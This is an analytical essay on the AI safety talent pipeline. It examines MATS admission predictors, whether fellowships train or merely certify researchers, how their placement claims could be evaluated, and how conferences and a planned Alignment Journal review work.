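Much of the analysis looks for things in an application that predict success. It usually counts an applicant as successful if at least one stream ranked them, whether or not they got an offer. It measures prediction by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

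Applicants to MATS took a commercial coding test from CodeSignal in the three rounds before summer 2026. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores predicted admission, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

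That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A test used for selection can look useless among the people selected even if it works well. Few low scorers get in, which leaves few to compare with the rest. Those who do usually have some other strength, such as an outstanding paper, which may help them as much as coding skill helps their colleagues. This effect can be large. In the analysis, the central score had an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants and 0.68 among the finalists it had helped to choose.

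To learn whether the coding test predicts good research, MATS would have to admit some applicants regardless of their scores, or at least correct for the narrow range of scores among fellows. It would also need a larger sample, because each correlation is based on only 57 to 71 fellows. Mentors' ratings are also a blunt measure, since a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in them. Information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences between fellows in the three cohorts.

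References are a clearer sign of closure. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. Part of the gap arises because many applicants who dropped out early had no reference on file. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9%, still less than half the first.

A referee inside the field may simply know good candidates, and may have supervised the kind of work that mentors want. In the previous cohort, mentors rated fellows with such a referee slightly higher than those without one, 7.65 against 7.31. But in a sample of 59, having such a referee did not help predict mentors' ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account. Reviewers who give such a reference extra weight would therefore probably be rewarding an applicant's contacts, since their scores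 already account for ability. The analysis nevertheless recommends showing this information to stream reviewers more prominently.

People who had applied before also did better. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical finalists the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, so the advantage persisted once applicants reached the mentors. Some people may have improved between attempts or learned how to write the application, while weaker candidates may have given up. MATS encourages people to reapply and says that earlier rejections do not count against them. In practice this favours people who can wait and who still want to join after being turned down, and sceptics of the field seem less likely to be among them.

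Selection rates show no clear difference by gender. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 7.0% of women (95% interval 4.9% to 9.8%) and 8.3% of men (6.7% to 10.2%) passed selection in 2026. The intervals, which show the range of rates compatible with the data, overlap heavily, and women had the higher rate in two of the three previous cohorts. The larger imbalance is in who applies, since women made up only 31% of the applicants whose gender was known. However, gender was missing for more than a third of the 2026 pool, and the data on race were too limited to conclude much.

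The share of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before summer 2026, according to the tables on education, although the accompanying text describes the opposite trend. MATS has therefore not opened up mainly to people without degrees. Academic credentials appear to have become more common among applicants, even though the field grew up outside universities.

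### Does it help to agree about the risks?

The summer 2026 form asked applicants to put a set of AI risks in order, and each answer was scored from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ranking. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by this score. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth, 5.3%, 8.4% and 10.5% in the next three, and 15.1% in the highest.

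The ranking question could filter out dissent. An AI ethics researcher might know the literature well and still rank discrimination or surveillance above loss of control. If the reference ranking puts catastrophic risks first, as MATS's mission suggests, that answer would lose marks, as would one from someone who thinks the extreme risks are too speculative to rank highly. MATS is open about wanting commitment. Its advice to applicants puts "mission alignment" first among the qualities that mentors look for, and the analysis describes the ranking question as one way to learn whether people are in AI safety "for the right reasons".

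But the score could also reflect familiarity with the field. A beginner would have to guess at the order, whereas someone who had taken a course or worked with safety researchers would know roughly what to expect and would probably also write a better research proposal. Low scorers would then fail mainly because they were less prepared, rather than because of their opinions.

The other measures of familiarity give this reading only limited support. If familiarity were the whole explanation, one might expect them to predict success about as well as agreement about risks, which had an AUC of 0.65. Years of involvement with AI safety had an AUC of 0.60, and the number of kinds of involvement had an AUC of 0.53. But both measures are crude, since only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer about years, and three superficial activities count for more than one serious project in a simple count of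 kinds.

A further test suggests that agreement reflects familiarity with the field, or at least general ability. Adding the agreement score to the central score raised the AUC among empirical finalists only from 0.68 to 0.71, and the uncertainty range included no improvement. Agreement therefore overlaps a good deal with the skills and experience that the central score already rewards. But the central score also favours research close to the field's own, so it may include some of the same preference for insiders.

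MATS could easily collect data to distinguish between the two readings. Beginners who guess should give scattered answers, whereas informed dissenters should give a few coherent ones, such as rankings that put present harms first. With a short factual quiz, MATS could compare applicants who know the same amount but disagree about the risks. A better test would be to have reviewers assess applications that differ only in how they rank the risks. Mentors' later ratings would not settle the question, because mission alignment is one of the four qualities they rate.

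Familiarity probably explains much of the gap, since few informed opponents of the field are likely to apply for a fellowship in it. But the score does not distinguish those who do apply from beginners. A low score does not rule an applicant out, since streams ranked about 17 of the 449 people whose scores were in the lowest fifth. But the analysis recommends that MATS keep the question as an effective screen that takes little effort to run, and giving it more weight would put informed dissenters who answer honestly at a greater disadvantage.

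### Complaints from inside

Some insiders have the opposite worry, that MATS admits too many people who care little about extreme risk. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka claimed that by the end of a recent programme, half the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He wrote that they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but that they contributed less to the field. He also thought the typical participant had become weaker over several cohorts.

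Kidd replied that, in his experience, the claim about half the participants was wrong. He said fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, going by mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. He agreed that they now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and he thought this was good. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but they attracted little interest. According to Kidd, a growing number of mentors mainly wanted people who could carry out research, and many believed fellows could learn strategic judgement on the job. He added that mentors might come to value strategic knowledge more as AI systems took over running experiments.

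Habryka accepted that people could often learn strategy later, but he was pessimistic about recruiting those who did not seem to care deeply about existential risk. He also doubted that mentors' ratings could settle the argument, since the ratings might have risen only because more mentors now wanted machine learning skills.

Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes took a middle position. They had met people in the later one who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but said most participants were very concerned about it. They guessed that the quality of participants had gone down slightly, though the earlier group had also contained more very incompetent people. Another commenter suggested that the change happened because the first programmes could draw on people who had followed AI safety for years, most of whom had already applied by the time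 the later programmes began.

*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an unconfirmed analysis, reports average ratings by mentors of 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 out of 10 in the three cohorts up to summer 2025, and 7.52 in the next. These figures show neither the steady improvement that Kidd described nor the decline that Habryka described, though Kidd may have had a longer period in mind.

The complaint that selection favours technical workers has more support. Applicants to the empirical track received by far the most offers, and that track's scoring formula gave no separate marks for strategic judgement. Better coders also tended to receive lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts with data (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This may be because weak coders needed unusual commitment to get in, so it doesn't show that good programmers care less about the mission.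 Policy applicants faced a different rubric, which replaced technical execution with analytical communication.

MATS could be both excluding informed dissenters and admitting engineers who are indifferent to AI risk. A question about the order of risks tests whether applicants know or share the expected answer, which they can give without caring much about any of the risks. About a fifth of the people whom streams ranked in summer 2026 came from the lowest two-fifths on agreement, so the programme is not ideologically uniform. Some of these people may be thoughtful critics, and others may just be good at machine learning.

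Another commenter accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment, in favour of easier and less useful work. Kidd said the complaint referred to two mentors. He considered their research important, but said one of them had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow, and that the decision had drawn on the selection committee and feedback from past fellows. The commenter then called the original remark "a bit cruel" and praised MATS as the best-run organisation they had come across. They still thought most of the field had the wrong priorities, and that MATS could not excuse its choices by deferring to a committee.

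A mentor in the same discussion said that fellows themselves are under pressure, because their careers gain most from projects that others can easily assess, even when a mentor would prefer them to spend the time thinking. For a recent cohort, this mentor deliberately chose people who would be happy to think for the whole programme without feeling that they had to produce something. But a newcomer with no doctorate and no coding skills wrote that they had struggled to find any mentor who offered this, and had been unsure whether to apply.

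## Do the training programmes make researchers or only certify them?

A fellowship can lead to a job in AI safety by teaching people to do research they could not do before, or by selecting people who already had the ability and giving them a credential that employers trust, which economists call signalling. Most fellowships probably do some of both, as universities do. If they mainly train people, expanding them gives the field more capable researchers. Otherwise, expansion mostly changes whom employers notice, and the people who decide on admissions shape the field more than the people who teach.

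Programmes usually advertise a placement rate, the share of former participants who now work in AI safety. A high rate is possible whether a programme makes researchers or only certifies them. Suppose a fellowship takes 60 people out of 2,000 applicants, and 48 of them, or 80%, later work in the field. They may have got their jobs because of what they learned or because the fellowship's name was on their CVs. They may also have got them without the fellowship, since reviewers chose them because they looked likely to succeed. The relevant measure is the programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

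### What the programmes publish

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and the Horizon Fellowship. Laura Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to search for their published claims and checked every figure herself.

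None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, such as rejected applicants. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect had only asked participants about it.

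The programmes gave their most impressive figures where readers were least able to check them. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, wrote in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define such a role or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

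Thomas-Walters concludes that the best-funded programmes tend to share the fewest details. Kidd, now chief executive of MATS, replied in the comments that AI Safety Camp had probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, whereas richer programmes had little reason to. Kidd may well be right, but this also means donors have been willing to pay without public evidence.

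The audit covers only what programmes publish. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's effects in detail several times and kept the results private. He doubted that an independent evaluation would necessarily be better, because Coefficient Giving employs most of the leading grantmakers in AI safety. He argued that evaluators need to know which research reduces existential risk, and that nobody can observe this directly in the near term. Insiders disagree even about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, has been good for safety.

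Several people disagreed with him. One commenter on the audit wrote that a grantmaker looks for the best grants on offer, which is a different job from measuring what an organisation has changed. Another pointed out that few people in AI safety have trained in evaluation, and that even complicated criteria should be clear before a study starts. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable. He said he would fund one himself if he had no conflict of interest, but that people with the right expertise were hard to hire.

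Kidd's difficulty is real, but it is much smaller when judging whether a fellowship changed what the fellow did next than when judging whether the fellow's research makes AI safer. Programmes that advertise placement rates already imply an answer to the first question. The criticism had some effect. ML4Good, which runs training programmes and was not among the 17, said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group, which ML4Good said it would aim to add for its next cohort.

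### What alumni report

When MATS opened applications for its ninth programme, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. MATS did not explain in the announcement how it had calculated these figures.

In an earlier survey, from the first half of 2024, MATS heard from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, but that figure combines the 49% who had a job or internship with the 29% who described themselves as working independently. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't respond worked in the field, to about 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field are usually less inclined to answer questions about it, so the true figure was probably below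 78%.

In the same survey, 49% of alumni who had progressed in job applications said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise. Only 8% said MATS had not contributed. MATS also reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who chose "possibly" may still have thought the publication was likely to happen anyway.

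Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. She argues that people that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. But their answer can also count in MATS's favour, because people seldom give up months of pay for something they expect to make no difference.

An unsigned page reports a later survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025, on the same website as the unconfirmed admissions analysis. There were 123 respondents, 106 of whom appear in the tables, and they had chosen to take part, so successful alumni are probably overrepresented. The table of how they thought MATS had helped them lists the following:

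| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the accompanying text, connections and validation matter most, and alumni name skills less often. In the table, however, skill is the most common single answer. The conclusion holds only if one adds together the answers about résumés, connections and references, which total 75. This total counts answers rather than people, since respondents could evidently choose more than one.

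Both surveys suggest that fellows gain skills and a credential, but neither can show how much each helps them. Alumni know what they learned at MATS, but not what they would have learned elsewhere in the same months, and few can know why an employer chose them. Several of the benefits also overlap. For example, a mentor's reference may reflect improvement during the programme or ability the fellow already had.

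### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

Programmes could learn more from records they already hold. Many applicants receive numerical scores, and those just above the admission cutoff are probably about as good as those just below it. A regression discontinuity design would compare the two groups' later careers, and if these diverge, admission is the likely reason. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome, with publications as a second. Both can largely be found in public profiles and conference proceedings, so the study would not need a survey. Programmes would still need past applicants' consent, or another documented legal basis, to use their scores this way.

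The design depends on scores being a poor guide to small differences in ability, and some evidence suggests they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale, first at an early stage and again in retrospect. The average rating hardly moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

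To illustrate the comparison, suppose a programme scores its applicants out of 100 and admits the 60 who get 80 or more. Twenty of these score between 80 and 82, and another 20 applicants narrowly miss with 77 to 79. Eighteen months later, 14 of the 20 who narrowly got in work full time in AI safety, and so do 10 of the 20 who narrowly missed. The programme can advertise that 48 of its 60 fellows, or 80%, work in the field. But half of the near misses got there without it, so the difference at the cutoff is only 20 percentage points (70% against 50%).

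Even the 20-point difference may overstate the effect of admission, because the admitted group had slightly better scores to begin with. A full discontinuity design corrects for this by fitting a line through the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and comparing the two lines at the cutoff. If each extra mark raises the success rate by 2 points, the 3-mark gap between the groups' average scores explains 6 of the 20 points, and admission accounts for the other 14.

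With only 20 people on each side, however, chance could produce a difference of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −10 to +50, so the programme might have slightly harmed its fellows' prospects or greatly improved them. An evaluator would need about 90 people on each side, or five such cohorts combined, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take nearly 400 on each side, or about 20 cohorts, and fitting the lines would take even more.

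Real programmes are at most slightly bigger than this. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS and 30 for ARENA, and even the 120 fellows that MATS lists for summer 2026 would be too few on their own. She therefore recommends pooling data across programmes, which would show whether fellowships work in general but not which ones do.

If the unconfirmed account of MATS's 2026 admissions is right, the central score decided only who reached the mentors, and at most about one in five of those applicants received an offer. Most applicants just above the cutoff therefore never became fellows, which would dilute any difference between them and the applicants just below it. Those who narrowly miss the cutoff can also join another fellowship, and the study would then measure MATS's advantage over the next best programme.

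The design could not by itself show whether a fellowship trains or certifies, since people just above the cutoff receive both the teaching and the label. To separate the two, an evaluator could give people on both sides of the cutoff the same research task some months later and have it marked by people who do not know who attended. If the fellows' work was no better but they had more job offers, the label would probably explain the offers.

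### Could a programme admit people by lottery?

Random admission would give stronger evidence. A commenter on the audit, who compared the programmes with work in global health, suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Researchers could then follow those admitted and those rejected for several years.

Kidd objected that AGI might be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers, and MATS cannot make them accept fellows they do not want. Kidd added that the most important results, such as new research organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

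Thomas-Walters answered that urgency was a reason to prefer her own design, which looks back at past applicants and takes nothing away from a current cohort. The commenter who had proposed a lottery supported this but warned that a programme could run the analysis in private and publish it only if the result was flattering. Programmes could prevent that by publicly registering their outcomes and methods before anyone looked at the data, as another reply recommended.

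Kidd's point about mentors rules out assigning fellows to them at random, but a lottery would still be possible if each mentor named twice as many acceptable applicants as they had places for and a draw decided between them. Another commenter on the audit argued that the order among such applicants is mostly noise, and suggested giving those who lost the draw a certificate as consolation. The certificate would also help to separate training from certification, because everyone in the draw would have proof of selection but only the winners would have attended. The separation would be imperfect, since only those who attended would get a mentor's reference and the contacts.

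A different objection applies to any comparison made at the cutoff. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good wrote that the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would not measure the programme's effect on those three. Another commenter worried that one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of its impact. Thomas-Walters replied to the second commenter that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, though none of the three people offered data. She did accept that her design is better suited to deciding whether to fund 70 places instead of 60 than to deciding whether a programme should exist.

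### More fellows than posts

A fellowship may help people get hired without adding anyone to the field. In the invented example, 24 of the 40 applicants near the cutoff found jobs. Suppose employers had only 24 posts and, without the fellowship, would have given 12 to each group. The fellowship would then have moved two jobs from the near misses to the fellows, and that alone would produce the 20-point difference.

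Thomas-Walters therefore counts a placement as growth only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition, which can't be tested without asking employers. The closest evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

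The second condition becomes harder to meet as the number of fellows grows. Weronika Żurek, whose review of talent shortages Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field, and Kidd estimates 2,000 to 4,000. If posts grow by about 21% a year, the rate McAleese found for technical staff, the field would add roughly 230 posts a year on his count and at most 840 on Kidd's, which leaves between two and eleven graduates for each new post. The real ratio is probably lower, since some people complete more than one fellowship, others return to a degree, and existing staff leave, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the field is not short of junior researchers.

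Employers describe the same imbalance. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. His report gives impressions rather than counts, and MATS chose the organisations. Interviewees described many talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even an organisation with money to spend can take on only as many juniors as its senior staff can mentor, so most look for people who can work with little supervision from the start.

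The shortage is likely to get worse for juniors. Interviewees expected to need fewer of them for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI agents do more of it. Experienced engineers already get more out of these tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept.

These conditions make references unusually valuable. A bad hire would take up time that supervisors don't have, so their safest choice is someone whom they, or a trusted colleague, have already worked with. According to MATS, this counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Supervisors give a lot of weight to praise from a known AI safety researcher but little to praise from a professor because, as one interviewee complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

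Competition strengthens the effect. An employer with ten applicants can set each of them a trial task. A commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* concludes that if 300 to 500 people apply for each post, many who are as capable as the winner get nothing. An employer with that many applicants needs a quick way to shorten the list, and a selective fellowship or a well-known former employer on a CV provides one, so applicants who have neither gain a reason to acquire one. The overview itself describes people who keep "fellowship hopping" instead of taking a job. As more applicants have one fellowship, it distinguishes them less, and a second one or a reference from a more famous mentor becomes worth having.

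This kind of certification is useful to employers even if fellows learn nothing, because a fellowship lets employers watch someone work for months, which an interview cannot do. Thomas-Walters agreed when a commenter made this point, and suggested measuring the benefit by asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person without the fellowship.

Some of the employers MATS interviewed would go further in this direction. They proposed four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others wanted longer observation, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Another proposal was a standard testimonial in which mentors would rate each fellow on qualities such as speed, communication, independence and "research taste",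 the ability to pick promising questions.

Who writes the reference matters a lot for critics. Someone with an excellent record in AI ethics may have the kind of academic recommendation that these employers discount. A fellow who thinks a mentor's research agenda is misguided needs that mentor to vouch for their research taste. The interviews contain no evidence that mentors rate fellows lower for disagreeing, but they show how much one mentor's opinion can matter. A standard form would let everyone see the criteria, but more employers would also see the same mentor's opinion.

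The best argument against treating the programmes as a queue for a fixed number of posts is that some fellows create new ones. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founders of another organisation, Timaeus, were more cautious in the 2024 MATS survey, saying that something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Kidd believes that without MATS and similar programmes, juniors would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would still struggle to grow. If a few founders account for most of a programme's effect, neither a placement rate nor a comparison at the cutoff will measure it. But new organisations also compete for senior staff, who are already scarce.

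### How many alumni join frontier developers?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of fellows who go to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the available figures instead show how many alumni work on capabilities, meaning on making AI systems more powerful.

In the 2024 MATS survey, one alumnus out of 72 (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. In a correction, MATS described the work of three alumni of its early programmes who had chosen this answer, two of them too late to be counted in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. By August 2025, Michael Dickens was citing data that put 80% of MATS alumni in safety and 10% in capabilities, in a comment on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*. The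 two capabilities figures may rest on different definitions, so the share did not necessarily rise.

Neither figure includes people on developers' safety teams, whom MATS would presumably count as working in safety. MATS says that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the same list includes the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR. The unsigned page on the 2025 survey of MATS alumni has a "frontier lab" column, with values from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. The page does not define the term, and most of the same respondents also appear under "AI safety org", so the column does not show how many alumni work on developers' safety teams.

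People disagree about whether such a job counts as a success. In the same discussion as Dickens, Holly Elmore wrote that recruiting for Anthropic is bad and that a talent programme's return might therefore be negative. Others would say that safety researchers are most useful at the companies that build the models. A placement rate doesn't reflect this disagreement, because it counts a safety job at a developer and one at a non-profit as the same outcome. Yet only the job at a developer gives control of the researcher's papers to a company with an interest in their findings.

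## How do conferences and a specialist journal change the way work is judged?

A mentor's reference is one person's opinion, usually given in private. A published paper lets strangers see what a researcher can do, but how much they can learn from it depends on who checked it and how carefully.

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides which is right. A researcher with no university or company post might write a paper proving that under certain conditions the judge cannot tell when a debater is lying, and include a small experiment. The paper could appear in five kinds of venue, and many papers pass through several.

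| Venue | Who judges the paper | Time | Credential | Cost to the author | How an outsider can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Any reader who comments | Hours or days | A reputation among forum users | None | Comment under the post |
| Preprint | Nobody, beyond basic screening | Days | A citable paper without review | None | Publish a reply elsewhere |
| Workshop | Organisers and volunteer reviewers | Weeks or months | A line on a CV, often without formal publication | Often travel and a ticket | Ask a question in the room |
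| Main machine learning conference | Reviewers, many of them authors of rival papers | About three months at the fastest | A publication that universities and employers recognise | Registration, travel and often reviewing duties | Usually through a separate paper or post |
| Alignment Journal (planned) | An editor and paid reviewers | One month is the long-term goal | A formal publication with a public assessment | None | Volunteer as a reviewer or submit a refutation |

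### From the forum to a main conference

A researcher who posts a proof on a forum gets comments within hours from the most interested readers and can correct the post in response. But readers can dispute the conclusion without checking the proof, so a lively discussion does not show that the proof is right. A preprint gives other researchers something to cite, but a critic usually has to publish a reply elsewhere, and later readers of the preprint may never find it.

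The Unjournal publishes expert evaluations of research that is already online. Its *Team Discussion* (2026) raised the question of whether to cover more technical AI safety research, and whether to evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord about the limits of a common training method. An evaluation would give a forum post something close to a public referee's report.

Workshops give papers a first formal review, but its quality varies. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) describe how they reviewed papers from ILIAD, a 2024 conference on the mathematics of alignment with about 120 attendees. They assigned each submitter two other papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Releasing nine papers took more than eight months, though the organisers thought it should take two at most. They were still pleased with the papers and had received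 enough submissions to continue.

A major machine learning conference gives the strongest credential of the first four venues, but it also handles far more papers. The AI association AAAI sent 22,977 papers to full review for its 2026 conference. To find enough reviewers, organisers often recruit people who have submitted other papers and use software to match each paper with reviewers who have published on similar topics.

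Even registering can be harder for someone without an institution. Many conferences handle submissions through the website OpenReview. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* warn that a new account can take up to two weeks to approve without an institutional email address, while an account with one works immediately. The conference's deadline is 12 October 2026, so an unaffiliated newcomer needs to register by about 28 September to be sure of submitting on time.

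Conferences have also begun to use AI in reviewing. All 22,977 AAAI papers received a labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation to accept or reject. The reviews cost less than a dollar each and were ready within a day. According to the Alignment Journal's overview of such experiments, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures in a survey with 5,834 responses. The AI was best at finding technical errors and worst at judging whether a paper was new or important. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. People chose whether to answer, so the survey may not represent everyone involved.

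An AI reviewer might therefore spot a mistake in the debate paper's experiment but would be less useful for deciding whether the result matters. This weakness is a bigger problem for unconventional work, because its importance is what reviewers are likely to dispute. Some respondents also worried that authors would start tailoring their papers to what the AI rates highly.

Other conferences have given AI a smaller role. In 2025 ICLR, another large machine learning conference, used it to comment privately on more than 20,000 reviews before authors saw them. It pointed out vague or unprofessional remarks, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was the original preferred the revised one 89% of the time. In 2026 ICML let authors and reviewers choose between a policy that bans language models from reviewing and one that allows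 them only for understanding a paper and polishing the wording of a review. About 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the ban and 30% the looser rule.

### Who may attend?

Some of the field's best-known meetings select people more than papers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, runs a series of Alignment Workshops. Its list, *Past Events*, includes San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco, London and, in July 2026, Seoul. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that the London meeting in March drew more than 200 researchers, policymakers and people from industry.

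These meetings are by invitation. People can request one through the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, but FAR.AI tells them not to expect a reply. The form accepts "Independent" as an affiliation, so the debate paper's author could apply. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, kyungeunlim, a newcomer who got into the London workshop, was surprised by how selective it was. That is one person's impression and does not show how many people FAR.AI turned away or why.

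Both the London and the Seoul workshops were off the record by default. Journalists could report a private conversation only if the other person explicitly agreed, and speakers in the main room could choose to make their remarks public. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* lists speakers from OpenAI, MIT and ETH Zurich, among others. These rules may well make people who work for AI companies franker about their employers' problems. But if a critic makes a good objection there, it leaves no public record, and people who were not invited cannot respond to it.

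Other events are easier to enter. ILIAD's 2026 conference, planned for 150 to 200 people in Berkeley in August, had free tickets, help with travel for those who needed it, and sessions that participants proposed and led, though people still had to apply. The Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford in May was free and welcomed people with no research experience, according to the events listing AI Safety Tracker. FAR.AI itself invited applications to a September workshop for academics near Boston, the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, although it described the workshop as invite-only.

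The conferences of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) combine a selective meeting with formal publication. The first was free, but attendees needed an invitation and had to submit a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. For the second, AAAI Press prepared the accepted papers for publication and registered each with a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite.

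The IASEAI proceedings appeared in July 2026 with 58 items. One paper, by Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and others, evaluates whether advanced models can act stealthily. Another compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Others cover bias, European law and an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The volume also includes *Mind the Gap!*, which calls for shared venues for AI safety and AI ethics. An AI ethics researcher can publish formally here without first accepting AI safety's priorities, although sharing a volume does not mean that the two communities work together.

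### What the Alignment Journal would change

The founders of the Alignment Journal think that no existing venue suits conceptual and mathematical research on alignment. In their view, established journals are slow, and their reviewers often do not know the problems behind the research. Machine learning conferences reward short-term gains in performance more than understanding, and their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. They consider workshops expensive to attend and bad at filtering papers.

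Their complaint about conferences applies to only part of the field. ILIAD's organisers, one of whom now helps run the journal, acknowledge that far more safety work takes place at conferences and in companies than in the field's early days. They say this work concentrates on near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment. A conference might therefore accept the debate paper for its experiment without anyone checking the proof closely.

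In early September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its editors and began inviting selected authors to submit papers. It had not yet published anything and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Many of its rules come from *An Alignment Journal*, a set of proposals from April. The founders asked for comments on these proposals, so the rules may change.

Under these plans, the debate paper would first appear as a preprint, since the journal requires one. An editor would then decide whether it deserved review. If so, its title would appear on the journal's website, where any researcher could volunteer to review it. One of the senior editors would usually recruit another editor to choose the reviewers and lead a confidential discussion. The reviewers would be anonymous to the authors, but if the journal accepted the paper, it would normally publish the reviewers' names.

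Acceptance would also prevent researchers from publishing the same work at a conference afterwards, because the journal will hold the final version of record. They can submit a conference paper to the journal, but only if they have added something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Adding proofs that the conference version left out is not enough.

#### Paying reviewers

The founders expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 a paper. They suggest starting at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review finished a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one finished two weeks early with the summary.

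The founders think spending an average of about $3,000 a paper on reviews is reasonable, because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Payment could also attract experts who suspect that reviewing for a new journal is a waste of time. But for short papers, the suggested scale rewards speed more than quality. An excellent review of a five-page paper would earn $200 more than an ordinary one, while finishing three weeks early would add $300. This is easy to fix, and the founders say they will change or abandon the payments if they have bad effects.

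Other problems will be harder to solve. Editors help to decide what counts as excellent, so they could favour reviewers they know. People who would have reviewed out of goodwill might start to treat reviewing as a job. Some reviewers cannot accept payment, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and many foreign students. The journal would let them direct the payment to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

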